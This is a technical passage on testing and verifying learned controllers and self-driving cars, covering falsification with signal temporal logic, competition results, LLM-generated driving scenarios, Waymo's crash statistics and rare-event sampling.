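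Geng and colleagues instead divide the states into regions and calculate a bound for each. With two regions, they could allow each a miss rate of 0.5% and take the 995th smallest of the 999 largest errors recorded there. The union bound then adds the miss rates for two regions instead of 100 images, and the total is still 1%. A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and divides the permitted miss rate among the regions. It gives more weight to regions that the system visits often and to early errors, which have more time to grow.

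Reachability analysis then uses whichever bound applies to the current state. Geng and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen probability, a new run stays inside the computed sets throughout. They tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In both cases the reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that vary only with time. When a set straddles several regions, the analysis splits into branches, so their algorithm merges similar branches to limit computing time.

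### Fog and low sun

The 99% figure depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. If engineers calibrate only in clear weather, a run in fog is not exchangeable with the others, so its rank is no longer equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. Runs in fog may all exceed the bound. If they did, and made up one run in 20, the overall miss rate would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the calibration data would not reveal the increase because they include no fog.

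Including fog in the calibration runs as often as it occurs in service does not solve the problem. Suppose 5 of 999 runs took place in fog. If the bound is the 990th smallest error, nine runs lie above it, and all five foggy runs could be among them. The 99% guarantee across all runs would still hold, but the system could fail whenever there is fog. A 99% bound for fog alone requires at least 99 foggy runs, and a bound for low sun on a wet road would need its own set of runs.

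A new controller also needs new calibration runs, because it takes the system through different states. Only 8.5% of the assumption labels in the survey by Li and colleagues concern sensing or perception.

### End-to-end driving networks and robot policies

A perception contract requires an estimate that engineers can compare with the true value, such as the distance to an obstacle. An end-to-end driving network may not produce one, because it maps camera images directly to steering and braking commands or to a planned path. Similarly, a vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs movements of a robot's arm and gripper.

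These networks vary enormously in size. PilotNet, NVIDIA's end-to-end steering network from 2016, had about 250,000 parameters. OpenVLA, an openly released robot policy from 2024, has 7 billion, and Google DeepMind's RT-2 from 2023 has up to 55 billion.

Formal results exist for small end-to-end controllers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates exactly one image for each state, and computes reachable sets on four benchmarks. The bounds are easier to compute without latent variables, but the proof covers only one appearance of each scene, so it does not account for changes in lighting.

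Larger networks usually contain attention layers, which weigh each part of the input by its computed relevance to the others. These layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and verifiers bound such products loosely. Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect by giving three distance-estimating networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the colour braking benchmark:

| Network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error |
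|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 metres |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 metres |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 metres |

The most accurate network was also by far the hardest to verify, so a developer who requires a proof may have to accept less accurate perception. OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the largest of the three networks, and nobody appears to have published a closed-loop safety proof for a policy of that size. The instruction "Put the cup in the sink" is also as hard to specify formally as a pedestrian in an image.

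*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports a talk in which Lei Ma of the University of Tokyo argued that large models need statistical analysis instead of yes-or-no proofs. Conformal prediction would suit them in one respect, because the computation it requires does not depend on the number of parameters. Engineers could measure how far a policy's commands stray from those of a trusted planner and treat the difference as a bounded disturbance. But if the policy passes an obstacle on the left when the planner passes it on the right, the difference would be too large for any proof to succeed, even though the policy may be just as safe.

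Zheng and colleagues propose that the large model describe the scene and that smaller components, which engineers can verify, choose the action. The description would be structured, with objects, positions and stated uncertainties, and the model could answer "unknown". A proof about the smaller components relies on this description, just as the braking proof relies on the estimated distance. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit her even though the smaller components meet their specification.

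## Searching simulations for failures

A robot policy with billions of parameters is far too large for today's proof tools, but an engineer can still run it in a simulator and see what happens. Falsification, the search for a run that violates the specification, requires little more than that. It treats the system as a black box and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a starting state and an environment, such as the lead car's braking over the next few seconds. Together they form a list of numbers, x.
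2. Simulate the closed loop under those conditions.
3. Score the run by how close it came to a violation.
4. Give x and its score to an optimiser, which picks the next x.

The search stops when a run violates the specification or when the simulation budget runs out. The network's size affects only how long each simulation takes.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators such as "always" and "eventually", each of which can have a time window. In STL, the cruise-control requirement reads

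always[0, 5] (gap − 10 − 1.4·v > 0)

where v is the ego car's speed. Such a formula is either true or false of a run, but it also yields a robustness margin:

- For an inequality, the margin is the amount by which it holds at that moment.
- "And" and "always" take the smallest of the margins they combine.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Take again the ego car that holds its speed of 30.2 from the least favourable start. The left-hand side of the inequality then changes roughly as follows:

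| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap − 10 − 1.4·v | 26.7 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 25.5 | 21.1 | 14.8 |

The formula says "always", so the robustness margin of the run is the smallest value, about 15.

The benchmark fixes the lead car's braking command at −2, but a search could vary it. A command of −3 lowers the margin to about 5, and −4 lowers it to about −6, which is a violation. The drop in margin between −2 and −3 can already guide an optimiser towards harder braking. A score that recorded only whether the cars collided would be the same for all three runs, because the cars stay more than 40 metres apart even at −4.

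### Choosing the next run

Random sampling does not use the scores. If one input in 100 leads to a failure, random sampling needs an average of 100 simulations to find one. It does badly when a failure requires several extreme values at once. Suppose a car exceeds a speed limit only if, in each of four successive time segments, the throttle is in the top tenth of its range and the brake is in the bottom tenth. Only one random input in 100 million meets all eight conditions.

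Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of inputs, combine those with the lowest margins and change some of them at random. They can handle many variables and irregular scores, but Corso and colleagues point out that the algorithms are not guaranteed to converge.

When a single simulation takes minutes or hours, Bayesian optimisation is often a better choice. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict the score of any untried input and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The next simulation tests an input whose predicted score is low or highly uncertain. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables or a large number of runs.

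Tree search builds a failure step by step. It stores partial runs and extends the promising ones, so it does not have to simulate every run from the beginning. One variant starts from a failure and grows the tree backwards in time. This variant was better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise controller. However, tree search usually needs a simulator that can replay a run exactly, and the backward variant needs one that can start from any state.

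Reinforcement learning trains an adversary, a policy that observes the current state and chooses the next disturbance, such as how hard the lead car brakes. The method suits long runs and simulators with some randomness, but training can take many simulations and is sometimes unstable.

Generative models can produce whole runs or inputs. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic turns random noise into plausible vehicle movements, and an STL margin can steer it towards dangerous ones. A language model can take the requirement and the earlier scores as input and generate the next test to try.

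### Finding any failure or the most likely one

Falsification accepts any failure:

find x such that the run f(x) violates φ

Most-likely-failure search also needs a probability model p(x) of the environment:

maximise p(x), subject to f(x) violating φ

Suppose the lead driver makes five braking decisions, one per second, and brakes hard with a probability of 0.1 each time. In one failing run, the driver brakes hard twice, and the run has a probability of 0.1² × 0.9³, or 0.73%. In another, the driver brakes hard four times, and the probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.009%. Falsification can stop at either run, while most-likely-failure search ranks the first higher because it is 81 times as probable.

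Adaptive stress testing turns this objective into rewards, so that tree search or reinforcement learning can optimize it. At each step, the adversary receives log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance it chose. If the run ends without a failure, a penalty λ is subtracted from the total. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rewards in a failing run add up to that run's log probability. In the example, the totals are −4.9 and −9.3. A run with no hard braking scores −0.5 before the penalty, so λ has to be large enough to bring its total below that of a failing run.

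The result depends on p. If engineers estimated p from drives on dry roads, p gives icy roads little or no probability, and the search avoids them. The most likely failure also does not show how often the system fails, since thousands of less likely failures may add up to a larger probability.

### ARCH-COMP 2026 results

The competition that compares reachability tools also has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini et al., 2026) describes eight tools. Each tool made ten attempts to falsify each requirement it entered, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Two of the models have neural-network controllers, one that holds a magnet in the air at a target position and one that regulates a steam condenser.

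The table compares random sampling with four of the search methods. ForeSee combines tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, GLLMPro prompts the language model GPT-5 for inputs, and ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the mean number of simulations per success in brackets. A dash means the report lists no result.

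| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds if engine speed stays low | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Spacing rule for a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (52) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |
| Magnet settles near its target | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | – | 10 (158) | 10 (76) |
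| Magnet settles, with a looser tolerance | – | 5 (809) | – | 10 (170) | 0 |

GPT-5's first proposal broke the speed limit of 120 in every attempt. Its prompt kept the signal names "throttle" and "brake", so full throttle with no braking was an obvious guess. The benchmark has also been public for years, and the model may have seen it in training. GPT-5 did worse than random sampling on the spacing rule, where the signal names are less helpful.

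The magnet's controller is easy to falsify in the original version, where the magnet must come within 0.065 of a target position of 2. Even random sampling always found a violation. Widening the tolerance to 0.085 made failures much harder to find. ConBO-LS found none, although GLLMPro still found one every time.

These numbers are not a fair ranking of the tools. ConBO-LS had to split one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. GLLMPro's count excludes proposals the tool discarded before simulation, and some teams tuned their tools for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner. Their benchmark set includes no drone or robot arm with a learned controller, so it gives no success rates for either.

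### Learned driving models in generated traffic

Searches against driving models have to produce believable traffic as well as failures. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded scenes or samples from a diffusion model and changes them as little as possible to make an STL formula true. The formula might require another car to cut in at an unsafe distance. A scenario counts as valid only if the manoeuvre happens as specified and the ego car still has a reasonable way to respond.

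With one set of parameters for all scenario types, their method produced a share of valid scenarios 14 percentage points higher than that of a method tuned separately for each type. Starting from written descriptions, they obtained at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public driving data could express. Learned planners failed more often in the edited scenes than in the originals. Further training on the edited scenes lowered one planner's failure rate on critical scenarios.

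Tests of this kind can produce very high failure rates. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), a language model wrote the traffic scenarios, and the driving models under test had a collision rate of 87%. The rate rose to 93% when a validation step checked the scenario code first, and it was still 69% after fine-tuning with validated scenarios. Because the generator is designed to produce dangerous situations, these rates do not measure how often the same models would crash in ordinary traffic. But the increase from 87% to 93% suggests that faulty scenarios can make a driving model look safer than it is.

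### Scenic and scenarios written by language models

Engineers need a way to describe a whole family of situations and let the computer draw examples from it. Scenic is a programming language for this purpose. Two lines are enough to place a second car at a random distance ahead of the ego car:

    ego = new Car
    new Car ahead of ego by Range(20, 40)

Each time Scenic runs the program, it draws a new distance between 20 and 40 metres. More lines can set the weather, give the cars behaviours and reject unwanted scenes. A search can look for values that cause a failure. Scenic programs work with driving simulators such as CARLA, which is free and popular in research.

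Writing such scripts by hand is slow, so researchers ask language models to do it. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, collected 123 scenario descriptions from vehicle regulations, crash typologies and a driving contest. Their program splits each description into parts, such as the road layout, the ego car and the other road users, and generates the code for each part in turn. *Text2Scenario* (2025) fits a description into prepared building blocks. Bauerfeind and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, cite an earlier comparison of prompts on 100 cases. The share of usable scripts varies enormously:

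| Method | Scripts that compile or run |
|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic, part by part | 76% |
| Assembling stored snippets, same descriptions | 30% |
| Whole script at once, same descriptions | 16% |
| Text2Scenario with ChatGPT-4.0 | 87% |
| Text2Scenario with ChatGPT-3.5 | 20% |
| Prompt with examples and reasoning steps | 90% |
| Prompt without examples | 9% |

The figures come from three separate comparisons that used different sets of descriptions, so the 90% is not evidence that a careful prompt beats Chat2Scenic. In the *Text2Scenario* study, human experts with unlimited time to debug their scripts came close to 100%.

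A script that compiles can still describe the wrong situation. Chat2Scenic extracts the weather from the description and defaults to clear weather at noon when confidence in the result is too low. A test meant for heavy rain could therefore run in sunshine without an error message. Checking the scene against the description catches such mistakes. *TrafficAlign* compared 120 machine-made scene descriptions with hand-made ones and found few errors, including a wrong lane number and a wrong type of road user.

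### Flat scores

A score can stop guiding the search when it combines quantities of different sizes. One of the competition's requirements says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4. To violate it, a run must keep the engine below 3,000 rpm and still reach a speed of 35. The robustness margin is the larger of two numbers:

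- peak engine speed − 3,000
- 35 − peak speed in the first 4 seconds

A run that peaks at 4,000 rpm and a speed of 10 has a margin of 1,000. Raising the speed to 34 brings the run much closer to a violation in one respect, but the margin is still 1,000, so it doesn't guide the optimiser towards higher speeds.

Dividing each number by a typical value, as Zeng and colleagues do, helps. With typical values of 3,000 for the engine and 35 for the speed, the same change lowers the margin from 0.71 to 0.33. However, an engineer with a new system may not know sensible values in advance. ForeSee avoids the comparison by optimising one part of the formula at a time. Neither method helps with a requirement that depends on a yes-or-no event, such as whether a network detected a pedestrian, unless the engineer can find a continuous quantity behind it, such as the network's confidence.

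### Implausible adversaries and repeated failures

An optimiser that is free to move the other cars however it likes will make them ram the ego car. No controller could avoid such a crash, so finding it does not help engineers improve one. They can narrow the permitted ranges, penalise drivers who break traffic laws, or use the probability model of adaptive stress testing.

Zeng and colleagues require that the ego car be able to avoid the danger. When one objective controlled both cars, the ego car's safety goal also pushed the attacker away and cancelled the cut-in. When they optimised the attacker against an ego car that was already reacting, the attacker chased it and braked to a standstill. Their method therefore first fixes the attack against an ego car that has not yet reacted, then works out the ego car's response. In one of their examples, the ego car avoids a crash by braking at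 2.8 metres per second squared, so a planner that crashes in that scene is at fault.

Excluding implausible behaviour can also hide real dangers. Drivers break traffic laws, and a pedestrian could run across a motorway at night, however unlikely that is. Any restriction on the adversary is therefore an assumption about real behaviour that needs its own evidence.

Searches also tend to find the same failure repeatedly. In the cruise-control example, braking commands of −4, −4.1 and −4.2 all produce a violation for the same reason, and an optimiser that has found one tends to keep searching nearby. A list of 1,000 failing runs may therefore contain only one defect. To reduce this repetition, some tree searches add a new state only if it differs enough from those already stored. Corso and Kochenderfer proposed searching for a short temporal-logic description that fits many failures, such as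 "the lead car brakes hard within the first two seconds". Engineers can use the description to identify what to fix, then search the repaired system for other defects.

### Simulators that give different verdicts

Falsification assumes that the same input produces the same run, but many simulators do not guarantee this. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel as possible causes of differences between runs. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails under identical settings is called flaky.

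Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how a failure was defined, and the researchers discarded them. *SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones also behave differently between simulation runs, as well as between simulation and reality.

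Optimisation can make the problem worse because the optimiser keeps the inputs with the lowest scores, and some of these scored low only by chance. Tree search is affected differently, because it relies on replaying stored parts of a run.

Repeating each test can show whether its result varies between runs, but this takes a lot of computing time. A test that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing five repeats in a row. For one that fails a tenth of the time, the chance is 59%. Discarding flaky tests takes less computing time but is risky, because if a tiny difference in timing decides whether the simulated car crashes, the real car may be just as sensitive.

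The same test can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) therefore proposes using several simulators during the search. If a test fails in all of them, a simulator bug is less likely to be the cause, but the simulators may share a wrong assumption about tyres or rain, which only a comparison with the physical system can reveal.

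*ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) introduced independent checks to the competition, and they uncovered several problems. In 2026 the checker rejected some of one tool's failing inputs because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees but had to be below that. The tool had used slightly smaller values, which were rounded up in the results file. Other failures went unconfirmed because the tool FalCAuN examines signals only at separate points in time.

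### What "no failure found" means

A search that finds no violation can be weak evidence that none exists. For the speed limit of 120, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, while GPT-5 found a violation with one simulation.

The steam condenser's recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, must hold the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run. In the 2025 competition, a tool called FReaK found violations in all ten attempts with freely shaped input signals, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and none of the tools that tried that year found a violation, either with freely shaped signals or with signals limited to 20 equal segments. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the network was safe.

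The statistical estimates reported with a search can also mislead. The tool Part-X estimates what share of the input space leads to failure. For a rule that a car must stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X's upper bound on this share was zero at 95% confidence, even though it found violations in all ten attempts. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 1% of inputs fail.

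A report of an unsuccessful search is therefore useful only if it states what the engineers searched. Readers need to know which quantities varied and over what ranges, how often each could change during a run, which versions of the controller and simulator the engineers used, and how many simulations the optimiser ran. They also need the smallest robustness margin, because a search that reached 0.1 came much closer to a failure than one that never went below 15. For the cruise controller, the report might state that 1,500 simulations varied the lead car's braking command between −2 and −3 on a dry road. Readers could then see that the search had not covered ice, fog or a third car cutting in.

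## Estimating how often the system fails

In the 2026 falsification competition, random sampling missed every violation of the speed limit of 120 in 15,000 runs. Those runs still limit how common violations can be among randomly drawn inputs. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the bound:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
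- n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds for small p. After 15,000 runs without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/15,000, or 1 in 5,000. If p were larger, the probability of seeing at least one failure in those runs would have been above 95%.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A driver can easily produce the violating input by holding the throttle fully open, but a generator that keeps picking new throttle settings at random almost never does. The 1 in 5,000 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often human drivers would break the limit.

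### RAND's 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, the fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

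Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before release. In 2016 this was hard to dispute, because no fleet had come close to driving the distance such proof would require. By the end of June 2026, one company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Most of those miles were driven in commercial service, so they are evidence about cars already on the road.

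### Waymo's crash record

That company is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers, and in September 2026 Waymo extended it to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it reports:

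| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require it to file, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human rate.

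A comparison of Waymo's crash rate with the human rate has to count crashed vehicles on both sides, because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If an analyst counted crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo, and divided each by the miles those vehicles drove, Waymo's rate would look almost twice as high as it should relative to the human rate.

The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones, which made up nearly half of their injury crashes.

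Waymo's staff produced this analysis, using a method based on peer-reviewed papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, but they would still have to accept or replace the choices behind the human benchmark.

### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made different choices. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 977 incidents that companies testing or operating driverless cars had reported from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were trivial, such as a parking gate touching a car. They removed incidents that were not crashes, took place off public roads or happened under manual driving, which left 736. They then read the description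 of each and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

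Some results for individual cities or crash types rest on very few crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's later data, which cover more than five times the mileage, show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark.

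Only two of the 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Nobody has published how many miles Waymo's cars drove on wet roads, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for those conditions. They also could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo published its mileage. Their study judged the crashes independently, but its crash rates rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

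### Two human benchmarks for San Francisco

The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars crash less. They disagree a great deal about how often people do. These are injury crashes per million miles:

| City | Human drivers, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo | Waymo cars, IIHS | Waymo cars, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.52 |
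| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost all of the difference between the human rates. In San Francisco, it would raise the human rate of 1.27 only to about 1.9, and Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times higher than that. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, while Waymo weighted the human rate towards the busy districts its cars serve.

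Weighting by district is reasonable, since a taxi in a crowded centre meets more hazards than a commuter in a suburb. But the size of the published benefit depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, about 500 of them in San Francisco. If the human rate in San Francisco were 1.9, Waymo's cars there would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 90% fewer, but the number avoided would fall to about 100.

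Both benchmarks include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so neither represents a good driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a car "safe". They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car's airbags still deploy, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

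### Serious injuries and deaths

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three events. If the human benchmark is right, the uncertainty from such a small count gives a range of about 85% to 99%. This is a strong result for the five cities together, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. Waymo had no serious crashes in the Atlanta area, for example, but the benchmark predicts only about two over the distance its cars drove there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

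Fatal crashes are rarer still. Human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles, a higher figure than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle involved. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have none a third of the time. Waymo's having none over those miles is therefore only weak evidence that its rate is lower than theirs.

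At the human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over the 271.3 million miles. A fleet driving that distance could have at most one fatal crash and still show a statistically significant improvement. A fleet with exactly half the human rate would have one or none only about 20% of the time, so it would usually fail to show that it was safer.

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths, and it does not report them separately. It instead cites a simulation study in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, and they do not show whether the software causes kinds of fatal crashes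 that human drivers do not.

### A model of a careful driver

Crash records cannot provide a benchmark for sober, attentive driving because, according to Waymo, nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) describes a computer model that can be used instead. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo and three at Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and uses it as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark" for its own software.

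The model's theory, active inference, holds that people act to keep unwelcome surprises to a minimum. At each moment the program does the following:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that image grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey traffic rules, and it drops that preference once the vehicle breaks them.
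3. It scores how badly the current plan fits those predictions and adds up the scores over time. Only when the total reaches a threshold does it look for a new plan, which produces a human-like delay.
4. It compares a limited number of plans for braking and steering. Moving a foot between the pedals costs 0.2 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: a lead car brakes suddenly, and an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested the model, without further changes, in a third situation, where another car fails to give way at an intersection. They report that the model closely reproduced when the human drivers in the simulator studies reacted and which manoeuvre they chose.

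An engineer can replay the same conflict with the model and with the software under test. If the model avoids the crash and the software does not, the software has done worse than a careful driver. The engineer can also compare impact speeds to assess severity. The comparison cannot give a crash rate, because that depends on how often such conflicts arise. It also depends on the model's parameters. For example, a higher threshold in step 3 makes the reference driver slower to react and easier to beat. The company that needs to pass the test helped to design it, though peer reviewers have examined the design.

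### What a software update does to old miles

The 3/n bound assumes that every trial has the same failure probability p. A new version of the software may have a different p, so strictly speaking, the count of trials restarts at zero with each new version.

Suppose a version drives 15 million miles without a serious crash before the next one replaces it. The bound for that version is 3/15, or 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, which is about the human rate and roughly 18 times Waymo's average across all versions. If an update had made the cars ten times as likely to have a serious crash, they would still have had none over that distance about one time in five.

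Waymo combines the miles from all versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. It notes that researchers studying earlier safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, even combined data from different manufacturers' products. This is a sound way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it cannot show that the latest version is as good. In the example, the faulty update would add about one and a half serious crashes to a total of three over 271 million miles, an increase that nobody could distinguish from chance.

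Miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence about the updated system, because an update usually leaves most of the system unchanged. An engineer could, for example, give each old mile a tenth of the weight of a new one, but road data provide no basis for choosing a tenth over a half or a hundredth. Hardware changes raise the same problem. In July 2026 Waymo was testing its sixth-generation system on a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Waymo bases its release decisions on a separate set of tests for each new version, many of them in simulation.

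### Importance sampling

A simulator can test a new version overnight, but plain random sampling wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. If each run fails with probability p, engineers expect np failures in n runs, and the relative error of their estimate of p is about 1/√(np). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes about 100 million runs, or 32 years on one computer at ten seconds per run.

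Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the natural probability density of a case x and q(x) the density from which engineers actually draw. Each failing run then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of all failing runs, divided by the total number of runs. If the sampler draws a case 1,000 times too often, each occurrence counts for a thousandth, so on average the two effects cancel. This works as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can occur naturally.

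Take a single disturbance x, such as the strength of a gust, that follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails when x exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. If engineers shift the mean of the sampling distribution to 4.75, half of all runs fail. The weight becomes

w(x) = exp(−4.75·x + 4.75²/2)

which is about 0.0000126 at x = 4.75 and falls quickly beyond it. With these weights, about 540 runs give the same 10% error as 100 million runs without them.

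### The cross-entropy method

It is obvious where to put the new mean in the example, but not in a driving simulator with hundreds of variables. In theory, the ideal sampler draws only failures, in proportion to their natural probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to determine it. Building that sampler requires already knowing the failure probability, but engineers can approximate the sampler step by step.

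The cross-entropy method starts from the natural distribution, keeps the most dangerous tenth of the runs, and moves the sampler towards them. It takes its name from a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, minimising that measure amounts to setting the new mean to the weighted average of the runs it kept. With plenty of runs per round, the gust example goes as follows:

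| Round | Sampler's mean | Keep runs above | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.95 |

In the fourth round more than a tenth of the runs fail, so the method keeps all the failures and stops. With 1,000 runs per round, finding the sampler takes 4,000 runs, and the final estimate takes several hundred more. Schumann and colleagues use the same method to let their simulated driver find a good evasive manoeuvre.

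The method needs a score that shows which runs came closest to failure, such as the robustness margin from falsification. It also needs a family of distributions that fits the failures, because a single bell curve cannot cover two separate groups of failures well.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no new distribution and no weights of this kind. It divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. For a car behind a braking truck, the levels could be ever smaller gaps, ending in a collision:

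P(collision) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(collision, given the last level)

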